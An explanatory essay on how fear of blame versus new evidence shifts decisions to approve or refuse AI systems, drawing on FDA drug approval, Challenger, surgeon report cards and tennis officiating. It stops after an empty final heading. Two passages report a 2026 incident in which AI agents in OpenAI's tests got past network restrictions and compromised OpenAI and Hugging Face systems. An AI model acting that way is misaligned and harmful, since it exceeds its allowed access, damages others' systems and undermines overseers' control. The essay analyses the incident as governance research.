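# How accountability for serious harm changes decisions to approve or refuse AI systems

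## Who approves AI systems and the two ways to be wrong

An AI system reaches the people it affects because someone with authority approved its release, its use in a welfare office or hospital, or its continued use after a fault was found. Accountability means having to explain such a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Executives, officials and regulators know they may have to give that explanation after a serious harm, such as a death, a breach or a wave of false accusations. This changes what they will accept beforehand and can lead them to refuse systems they would once have approved.

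The people in charge may make such a change because they have learned that the danger was larger than they thought, or because they have learned what happens to people who approve things that go wrong. Most of the measured evidence on which explanation is right comes from older approval systems, especially those for medicines, as do the basic ideas.

### The approvers

A company decides whether to approve a model or product at the end of a release review, the checks and sign-offs it requires before release to users. A committee or the chief executive may make the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer make the "ultimate determination" on deploying Claude models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject an internal safety group's recommendations.

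The second approver is the official who signs off a public agency's use of AI, for example in a ministry or police force. Somebody else usually built the system, and the official may have little means of inspecting how it works. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) expect most decisions involving advanced AI to be made in public agencies, banks, insurers and factories rather than in the laboratories that build the models.

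A regulator approves or refuses other people's products and can later withdraw its approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that argues for a similar approval regime for the most capable AI models.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A wrongful approval allows a system that causes harm a correct decision would have prevented. A wrongful refusal blocks or delays a system whose benefits would have outweighed its harms. The statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error" don't help distinguish these errors, because writers on drug approval use them in opposite ways. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) calls the approval of an unsafe drug a type II error, while the abstract of *Drug Evaluations* calls it a type I error.

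Suppose a hospital adopts a triage system that sends home a man who is having a heart attack, and he dies. The victim can be identified, the hospital has a log of what the system recommended, and a court can trace the death to the person who approved the system. Now suppose the hospital turns down a system that would have caught heart attacks its doctors miss. Some patients die who would have lived, but nobody can tell which ones, so their families don't know they have grounds for complaint and an inquiry has no specific death to investigate.

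Critics of the FDA have made this point for decades. NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest* summarises the argument of Henry Miller of the Hoover Institution that a harmful approval brings media attacks and a congressional investigation, while a wrongful refusal is usually a "nonevent". Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, quotes Alexander Schmidt, who said as FDA commissioner in 1974 that he could not find one congressional committee in the agency's whole history that had investigated a failure to approve a new drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* adds that the regulator tends to correct a wrongful approval because the injuries show up, whereas a refused drug treats nobody and so produces no evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

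These writers want a more permissive FDA, and an incentive to refuse too much does not prove that the agency does so. Viscusi and Zeckhauser are also critics, but they have evidence from FDA officials themselves. In the early 1980s they trained officials in decision analysis and asked why they would not base decisions on their own best estimates of an uncertain risk. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had never approved it for that use. Apart from fear of blame, people also tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias.

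The people harmed by a refusal are sometimes visible. People with AIDS knew that they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for. They protested at the FDA in October 1988, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. The effects of a refusal are also visible inside a company, because the launch slips, a rival ships first, and the sales team can estimate the lost revenue. A chief executive may therefore feel the effects of a wrongful refusal much more than a civil servant does.

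### The approval threshold

How much risk should an approver accept? Take a system that yields a benefit B if all goes well and does a harm H, in the same units, if it does not, and let p be the probability of harm. Approving is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average. Refusing is worth nothing. So approving is worthwhile when (1 − p)B is larger than pH, which rearranges to

p < B / (B + H).

The fraction on the right is the approval threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which a decision-maker will still approve. Doctors have used the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease since Pauker and Kassirer (1980) published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Their rule, as restated in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). The two rules are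 identical if p is the probability that the patient is not ill and the treatment can only hurt. Pauker and Kassirer also considered a third option, ordering another test first. AI approvers can similarly run another round of evaluation or release the system to a few users, so the two-way choice is a simplification.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 1 and H is 99. The threshold is then 1/100, so the system is worth approving for everyone affected, taken together, if the chance of serious harm is below 1%. If the harm is ten times as large, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. So a probability alone is an incomplete standard where harms vary in size, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore proposes basing limits on AI misuse on expected harm, which combines probability and size, and counting only the harm that AI adds to what would happen without it.

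Few approvers write down their threshold. One that does is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) present this figure as a model in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They found no AI developer that stated its tolerance this way; each set it implicitly through its choice of safeguards. An organisation's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that it says it will accept, or shows by its decisions that it accepts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and it rules out deployment when the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it does not specify what probability of such an incident is acceptable.

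So far the approver has weighed everyone's gains and losses as if they were personal. Real approvers do not receive all of the benefit or suffer all of the harm. Say that an approver gets credit for a share c of the benefit and pays, in reputation, career or legal liability, for a share k of the harm. Approving is then personally worthwhile only when (1 − p)cB is larger than pkH, that is, when

p < cB / (cB + kH).

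With B = 1 and H = 99 as before, the threshold moves a long way:

| Approver | Share of benefit (c) | Share of harm (k) | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Agency official | 0.05 | 0.5 | about 0.1% |
| The same official after a scandal | 0.05 | 1 | about 0.05% |
| Executive whose company rewards launches | 0.5 | 0.05 | about 9% |

Only the ratio of k to c matters. An official with 5% of the credit and 5% of the blame would have the same 1% threshold as the public, so a small personal stake does no damage unless the two shares are unequal. If a system has a 0.5% chance of serious harm, approving it is worth 0.5 on average to everyone affected, half of the full benefit. It is worth −0.2 to an official whose share of the blame is larger than their share of the credit, as in the example, so that official refuses. At a 5% chance of harm, approval is worth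 −4 on average to everyone affected but 0.23 to the executive, who approves. The refusal is too cautious and the approval is reckless, but neither person needs to be foolish or wicked to decide this way.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser use a weight w in much the same role. A drug that saves 15% of the patients who take it and kills 10% is just acceptable to someone with a w of 1.5, who counts each death the drug causes as one and a half times each life it saves. They prefer a w of 1, which counts the two equally. But a person may hold a higher w because they believe it is worse to kill than to fail to save, with no thought for their career. An observer cannot tell from decisions alone whether an approver has a high w or a high k.

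Recent work on AI focuses mostly on the executive's incentives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, describes harms that fall on outsiders, combined with competitive pressure against precaution, as classic moral hazard, which in economics means taking more risk when others bear the losses. In the model from *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm deploys more capable AI than is best for society when part of the loss from a security breach falls outside the firm.

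A race can have an even stronger effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. Each would suffer equally from a catastrophe whichever of them caused it, so the prospect of catastrophe does not affect whether they go first or wait. In the threshold, k should therefore count only the loss that an approver can avoid by refusing. A chief executive who would lose everything in a disaster may still act as if k were close to zero if a rival seems certain to run the same risk anyway. The model's remedy is a deposit that a developer must post before deployment and gets back only if deployment proves safe. A larger deposit raises the bar for deploying. These results come from models with assumed incentives, and they show what would happen if real executives faced those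 incentives.

### Evidence or blame

A decision can become stricter because either side of the inequality changes. In evidence-driven caution, new facts show that the danger is larger than the approver believed, so the estimate of p rises. In blame-driven caution, the personal or institutional consequences of being blamed have become more severe, so k rises and the threshold falls while p stays the same.

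Blame avoidance means choosing what is easiest to defend afterwards over what is expected to do the most good, and it can lead people to choose the more dangerous option. Viscusi asked 91 American state judges to imagine running a drug company and choosing between two versions of a drug. The old version had a well-established 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the patient. The best estimate for the new version was lower, at 1 in 150,000, but scientists disagreed, with estimates from zero to 1 in 50,000. Of the judges, 57% chose the old version. When asked why, most said that a known risk exposed the company to less liability. Dislike of uncertainty itself may also have played a part.

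Outside a questionnaire, the two causes are seldom so easy to separate, because one accident usually changes both. Suppose the official in the table is considering a system with an estimated 0.08% chance of harm, just under the 0.1% threshold, based on only one harm in 1,250 uses. If the next use causes harm, the record becomes two in 1,251, p doubles to 0.16%, and the official refuses because the evidence has changed. Now suppose instead that the accident happened at another agency, with an unrelated product. It taught the official nothing about this system, but the press and the legislature attacked whoever had approved the product. The estimate stays at 0.08%, but k doubles from 0.5 to 1, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and the official refuses. In both cases, an observer sees an accident followed by a refusal, very likely with the same memo about safety.

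The more an approver already knows about a system's risk, the less one accident should change their estimate of it. If the record had been 100 harms in 125,000 uses, one more harm would have raised the estimate only from 0.08% to 0.081%, and a sudden refusal would look much more like fear. New AI systems tend to have short records, so a sharp reaction to a single accident is often reasonable on the evidence alone. Blame therefore doesn't explain every clampdown that follows an accident.

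OpenAI's decision to tighten its safety rules in the summer of 2026 is an example. Between May and July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused its largest training run and announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company had also concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed that the measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. That may well be true. The breach was both evidence of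 what such agents can do and a public embarrassment, and the decision to tighten the rules would look the same whichever mattered more to the company.

Looking at several decisions can give better clues about whether an approver's caution comes from evidence or from fear of blame. A newly discovered fault is a reason to be stricter only with systems that might share it, whereas a higher k affects every decision the approver makes. If caution fades once press coverage does, with no new facts about safety, it probably came largely from fear of blame. Neither clue is conclusive. For example, an accident may reveal that a whole method of testing misses faults, which is a sound reason to doubt every system that passed.

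Caution driven by blame is not necessarily excessive. If lawsuits or a liability law raise the executive's k from 0.05 to 0.5, the approval threshold drops from about 9% to exactly 1%, the level that suits everyone affected. The same tenfold rise would make the official's threshold, which is already bad, far worse. Caution driven by evidence can also be wrong. The official may learn something true about the system and still refuse it at a risk of 0.16%, even though that is well below 1%.

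### Judging the outcome or the process

An approver can be held accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they made it, given what they could have known at the time (process accountability).

The difference matters because good decisions sometimes end badly. Someone who approves a hundred unrelated systems, each with a 0.5% chance of serious harm, decides correctly every time by the 1% standard but still has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one cause serious harm. Outcome accountability punishes that person when harm occurs, so the surest defence is to approve fewer systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients. Judging by outcomes is also too lenient on the executive who approved a system with a 5% chance of serious harm, because nineteen times in twenty no such harm will occur.

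They propose a review that "judges the decision, not the outcome". Reviewers would check whether the approver had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. In the threshold, such a review lowers k for an approver who decided well and keeps it high for one who ignored a warning. In principle, it could also examine refusals, which are hard to judge by their outcomes, because a refusal leaves a record of reasons even when it leaves no identifiable victim.

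Process accountability can also fail if it covers only procedure. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments, but under the policy this review does "not" cover "substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review with every form complete and a poor estimate of p, so full process accountability also has to cover the quality of the reasoning. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a written record makes an approver answerable, but that the approver's name on it is "decoration" if the record can't lead to consequences.

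## Drug, spaceflight and surgery decisions after disasters, 1962–2010s

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market under existing law. But companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing with little supervision, and some American doctors had received thalidomide this way. When news of the birth defects in Europe arrived, Americans began to worry about how companies tested drugs.

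Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on the high prices that companies charged for new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide. The amendments it passed in 1962 gave the FDA control over tests on people, which addressed the danger that thalidomide had exposed. They also removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions and required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. Kefauver had sought the effectiveness requirement, which had little to do with the birth defects thalidomide caused. A disaster can therefore make approval stricter in ways unrelated to what it revealed, because it gives legislators a chance to pass rules they already wanted.

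Peltzman, an economist, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, he used data from 1948–62 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of formulas already available. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, some 25 more than companies introduced. He concluded that patients lost far more from effective drugs that never appeared than they saved on useless ones, and that the net loss was equal to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

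Peltzman's equation rests on only fifteen yearly observations, and new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. He attributes nearly all of that drop to market conditions, but researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries, and the law may only have coincided with the decline. His comparison with Britain addresses this possibility better, because British chemists faced the same science under a different law. The United States had 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71.

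The estimate of the net loss is weaker than the count because the 5–10% figure excludes any injuries the amendments prevented. Peltzman left drug safety to a longer study. Policymakers gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay in the archive of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation.

Companies may also have abandoned many drugs that no FDA official ever saw, so a fall in new drugs does not show how many the agency refused. By 1976, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million, ten to twenty times as much as in the early 1960s, according to another Cato Institute article. Development took most of a decade, up from a couple of years.

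### Patients, deadlines and Vioxx

In the late 1950s the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months, as the Harvard Gazette (2008) recounts. By 1991 the average review took 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains the FDA's behaviour by its concern for its reputation. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) describe an agency that wants to be known for both sound judgement and prompt decisions. An unsafe approval can damage its reputation for judgement, though perhaps only years later. The agency risks much less by sending an application back to the company, and it can also delay a decision without refusing the application. Critics from the 1970s to the 1990s therefore complained about slow approvals and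 said little about rejections.

However, an agency that protects its reputation will not always be cautious. Its behaviour depends on who can damage that reputation and for what, and organised patients learned to attack the FDA for being slow. AIDS protests in 1988 won a faster process for HIV drugs. In 1992 Congress extended the pressure for speed to all new drugs with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a bargain between the FDA, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would hire more reviewers and decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that promised a significant advance and twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month deadline to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed its target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, which is longer than the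 deadlines because an application can go back to the company and return for another round.

Carpenter and colleagues examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, its chances had dropped to about a twelfth of that peak. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month twelve and then moved to month ten when the deadline did, a shift that is hard to explain by differences in the drugs themselves.

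The researchers then tracked 337 drugs from the deadline era after they went on sale. A drug approved in the last two months before its deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black box", the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. These comparisons allow for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience.

FDA staff had disputed an earlier version of the finding, which Carpenter published with two other colleagues in 2008. They could not reproduce his numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that he had left out four or five black-box warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records had missed others. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures showed severe safety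 problems with 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the difference from nearly fivefold to threefold. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the 2012 analysis too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. One reason to doubt the finding is that difficult drugs may take longer to review and so bunch up at the deadline, an effect that statistical adjustment can only partly remove.

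Even on Carpenter's figures, the deadlines may have done more good than harm. About 85% of the drugs approved near a deadline had no severe problem, and patients got them sooner. The effect on officials is easier to establish. A delay now led to a quick and certain loss of money, while an unsafe approval still only risked damage to reputation much later. Extra staff can explain why reviews became faster on average, but not why approvals were rushed in the final weeks. Officials approved these drugs sooner for reasons unrelated to their safety, which is the opposite of holding back approval for fear of blame.

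The painkiller Vioxx was one of the drugs approved at the deadline, according to *News Briefs*, a medical newsletter. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The scandal helped make the FDA more cautious again, and in 2007 Congress gave the agency more power over drugs already on sale. Carpenter and colleagues note that the FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly from the spring of 2008.

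In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance that asked makers of drugs for type 2 diabetes for more evidence about heart risk. In June 2009 it declined to approve Takeda's diabetes drug alogliptin because the data did not meet the new standard. Scrip's *"Complete Response" Letters* reported that the additional studies would delay the launch until 2012 or later.

The guidance had a more immediate cause than fear of another Vioxx. In 2007, researchers had linked Avandia, a best-selling diabetes drug, to heart risks. The guidance set a stricter rule only for the drugs most likely to share that fault, which looks like caution based on evidence. Tabarrok, in *An FDA Report Card*, studied nearly 200 products launched between 2004 and 2012 and found wide variation among the FDA's review divisions. That is some evidence against the idea that the whole agency became more fearful, though the divisions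 also review very different drugs. The memory of Vioxx may still have made officials readier to act on the news about Avandia.

### Whether the standard suits the disease

Approval times and counts can't show whether the FDA is too strict or too lax, because that depends on how much each kind of error harms patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate the right standard for each disease.

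In these trials, half of the patients receive the drug and half receive a placebo or the existing treatment. Researchers turn the difference between the two groups into a score, and the drug passes if the score exceeds a set threshold. The usual threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. Statisticians brought error rates like this into medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where a wrong rejection wastes a batch of goods.

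Suppose that N people have the disease and that each half of the trial has n patients. Let c₁ be the harm per patient from approving a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ the harm per patient from rejecting an effective one. Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that an effective drug fails. If a new drug is equally likely to be useless or effective, the expected harm is

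½(Nc₁α + nc₁) + ½(Nc₂β + γnNc₂).

The term nc₁ covers the trial patients who take a useless drug. The last term covers the delay that each extra participant adds before an effective drug reaches everyone, with γ set at 0.00004. A larger trial reduces both errors but increases these two costs. For a trial of a given size, the total is smallest when the bar is at

d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d,

where d is the average score of an effective drug and a useless drug scores zero on average. If the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the bar belongs halfway between the two scores. As rejecting an effective drug becomes worse, the bar should come down.

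Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the harm of each wrong decision from American data on death and disability in 2010. They measured a disease's severity, c₂, by adding the deaths it caused to the years people lived with disability because of it, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as c₁ for every drug. For pancreatic cancer, c₂ is 0.71, so rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as harmful per patient as approving an ineffective one.

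| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The standard 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 paper and too lax for the other five. HIV/AIDS comes close to the standard because its severity figure reflects the treatments available in 2010. In 1988, when patients had hardly any treatments, the same method would presumably have produced a much looser standard, which is what the protesters wanted.

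The results depend on some generous simplifications. If only one new drug in five worked, more of the drugs tested would be useless, and the best approval standard would be stricter. Using a single c₁ also treats a drug that might cause another thalidomide disaster the same as one that might cause a rash.

The Mercatus Center, a research group that usually argues for lighter regulation, cites the 2015 paper for the claim that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious. The paper's calculation can't support that claim because it compares one fixed bar with the best bar for each disease, without showing why officials keep the fixed one. Fear of blame would not explain why the bar is too lax for diabetes and breast cancer. Habit would explain that, as well as why the bar is too strict for other diseases.

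### Challenger

The FDA usually decides whether to approve a drug before the drug is widely used, whereas NASA, the US space agency, repeatedly approved the same few space shuttles for flight and learned something from each flight. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold.

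After years of studying the decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule (*The Challenger Launch Decision*, 1996). The joint's design allowed for no damage to the seals. When engineers found erosion after an early flight, they calculated that a seal could lose much more material and still hold, noted that a second seal stood behind it, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later flights brought more erosion, and each safe return seemed to confirm the calculation. Engineers came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

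The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in such cold. They had little data on how temperature affected the seals. NASA managers attacked their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection.

If Vaughan is right, the decision went wrong mainly because the people in charge underestimated the danger. More fear of blame might have done little good, because they had put too much weight on a short record and believed the seals were safe enough. Even with a 5% chance of disaster on every flight, shuttles would have had about a 29% chance of completing all 24 missions that preceded Challenger's last. Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, object that analysts have often relied on single causes such as the normalisation of deviance. They map the hierarchy of NASA and its contractors to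 show how decisions at different levels affected one another.

The structure of that hierarchy affects which errors get through. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extends earlier work on redundancy, the use of several units to do the same job in case one fails. His theory covers both launching when NASA should have waited and waiting when it should have launched, and he applies it to the agency before and after the accident.

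Suppose three offices check each launch, and each misses 10% of real faults and objects to 10% of sound launches. If all three must approve, they let through only 0.1% of dangerous launches but hold up 27% of sound ones. If any one office can approve a launch alone, they let through 27% of dangerous launches and hold up 0.1% of sound ones. An extra checker therefore makes flights safer only if that checker can stop a launch, and this also delays more sound launches. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to require unanimous approval, as in the poll of stations before a rocket launch, where one "no-go" holds the launch.

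These figures assume that the offices make their mistakes independently. If they don't, several approvals can provide little more protection than one. NASA's offices relied on much the same engineering analysis, and the officials who gave the final approval never heard about Thiokol's objection.

NASA flew no shuttles for 32 months after the accident. It launched five in 1989, compared with nine in 1985. Every shuttle used the same kind of joint, so the evidence alone justified grounding all of them. But NASA fixed the joint more thoroughly than it fixed the reasoning that had let people accept the damage. In 2003, insulating foam from the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank hit its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven more people. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and engineers and managers had come to accept it much as they had accepted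 the joint damage.

### Published death rates for heart surgeons

In heart surgery, blame increased without an accident. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and each surgeon's rate in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. A death could now damage a surgeon's public record, although surgeons learned nothing from the published rates about how dangerous the operation was for a very sick patient.

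Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see things about a patient that the adjustment misses. Many surgeons also do too few operations for luck to even out, so a few unexpected deaths could put a competent surgeon at the bottom of the list. If the surgeon turned a patient away and the patient then died, the death would not appear in the surgeon's figures.

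A lower death rate after publication could mean better surgery or healthier patients. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) separated the two by following elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had a bypass. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on did not affect who was in this group. They also examined all elderly bypass patients. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states over the same years, and measured how ill each patient was by their hospital spending and days in hospital over the previous year.

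By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4–5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients did not. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Fewer patients had a bypass within a day of arriving at hospital. Average hospital spending per heart-attack patient over the following year rose by about 4%.

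Sicker patients did worse, with their rate of return to hospital for heart failure rising by 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier patients, against a base rate of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points if the researchers assumed that publication began to affect New York in 1993, but they found no significant rise if they assumed 1991. Healthier patients gained slightly. Publication also helped by sending more of the severely ill to teaching hospitals, whose teaching status the researchers took as a rough sign of quality. They concluded that the report cards had, on balance, harmed patients, at least in the short run.

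Other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion after finding large improvements in New York's results. Dranove and colleagues reply that those studies counted only patients who had surgery, so they could not detect harm to patients whom surgeons had turned away. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, but other surveys found little effect on decisions.

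The study's own checks weaken some of its results. Allowing New York and Pennsylvania to have separate long-term trends eliminated the average rise in heart-failure readmissions, though the gap between sicker and healthier patients remained. Using only nearby states for comparison made the increase in spending smaller and no longer statistically significant. The data also end two years after New York first named its surgeons, too soon to show whether the pressure eventually improved surgery.

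Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) raises the further difficulty that patients choose surgeons at the same time as surgeons choose patients. The post also cites later work by Chen and Meinecke, who, like Dranove and colleagues, found that surgeons selected patients and that quality improved when results were public. It suggests that report cards kept from the public have little effect of either kind. If so, publicity matters more to surgeons than information about their own results. Publicity may lead them both to operate more carefully and to avoid the patients who most need an operation.

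### What carries over to AI

An AI product with one narrow task can go through something like a drug trial. Researchers can test a program that reads chest scans on a known group of patients, compare it with doctors, and estimate how often a bad program would pass. A general-purpose model has no equivalent trial, because it may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and users find new uses for it after release. Developers and regulators have not agreed on a test population, a comparison or a passing score for such a model. The method that Isakov and colleagues use requires all three, so nobody can yet apply it to the model as a whole.

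The lack of a trial also leaves the approver more exposed to blame. An FDA official whose approved drug proves harmful can at least show that it met an accepted standard. Someone who approves a general-purpose model has test results and a judgement, and critics can attack that judgement once they know the outcome. Fear of blame may therefore affect decisions about these models more than decisions about drugs.

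The effect of deadlines should carry over well to AI, because a company that misses an announced launch date suffers a certain and immediate loss, while the harm from a hurried release is uncertain and comes later. If companies kept and shared the dates of their approvals, researchers could use Carpenter's method to check whether approvals bunch up just before launch dates and whether the systems approved then cause more trouble afterwards.

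The surgeons' case applies wherever someone publishes a count of harms. A hospital could improve an AI system's record by using it only on easy cases, just as a surgeon can by operating only on healthier patients. Anyone judging the system would need to follow all the patients who might have benefited from it, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients.

Like NASA, people who approve AI systems have to judge warning signs that have not led to visible harm. During the 2026 incident at OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. NASA's engineers had studied the O-ring damage for years and had an explanation for why it was safe, whereas OpenAI's had not yet worked out what the traffic meant.

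## How accountability changes judgement: research since the 1980s

### From an inquiry to a refusal

Most of the people who become stricter after a disaster had no part in it. Suppose a welfare agency uses a system that wrongly accuses hundreds of families of fraud. An inquiry names the official who approved it, newspapers print her photograph, and she loses her job. Her colleagues in other departments now know what can happen to someone who approves a harmful system, and k rises for all of them.

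When the next application arrives, a reviewer can reduce that personal risk in several ways. The reviewer can refuse it, which removes nearly all of the risk, or delay the decision, which does the same for as long as the delay lasts and leaves no refusal to defend. Asking for more evidence may uncover a real fault, and it creates a record that will look good at an inquiry. The reviewer can also pass the decision to a superior or a committee.

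A committee can make approval easier. In the earlier example, an official who bore all the harm after a scandal and got 5% of the benefit would approve a system only if its chance of serious harm was below about 0.05%. If she shares the blame equally with four others but keeps the credit for the project, her threshold rises to about 0.25%. If the five share the credit too, it stays at about 0.05%. Officials who fear blame and set up a committee to protect themselves may therefore accept more risk than any of them would alone.

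Political scientists have studied such manoeuvres since Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward choices off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave decisions to others or join whichever side is winning. Weaver was writing about elected politicians, but officials feel the same pressure indirectly, from ministers who want someone else to take the blame.

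Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* also covers officials and managers. An LSE review of the book lists his three types of blame avoidance. Presentational strategies change how an event looks, for example through excuses or by keeping quiet until the story passes. Agency strategies move formal responsibility to someone else, such as a contractor. Policy or operational strategies change what the organisation does, such as by following the rulebook to the letter, deciding in groups, or no longer offering a service that might go wrong. Refusing an AI system is an operational strategy. An agency that can blame its supplier may not need to refuse anything, so more fear of blame does not always mean fewer approvals.

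Professional tennis provides an unusually good test of how the exposure of mistakes changes decisions. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would show the whole stadium where the ball had landed. Wrongly calling a ball out was more awkward than wrongly calling it in, because the call stopped play and the umpire then had to decide whether to award the point or replay it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' first calls in 109 matches without the challenge system and 589 with it, using Hawk-Eye's records to establish where each ball had landed.

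Once tennis players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls in. Wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls up to 20 mm inside it. The overall error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance. The balls were no harder to judge than before, and the main change was in which mistakes officials made. After a public reversal, officials in the same match shifted their calls away from the kind of mistake it had exposed. Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, and the estimates are less precise when the researchers compare only tournaments observed both with and without them.

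### What laboratory experiments found

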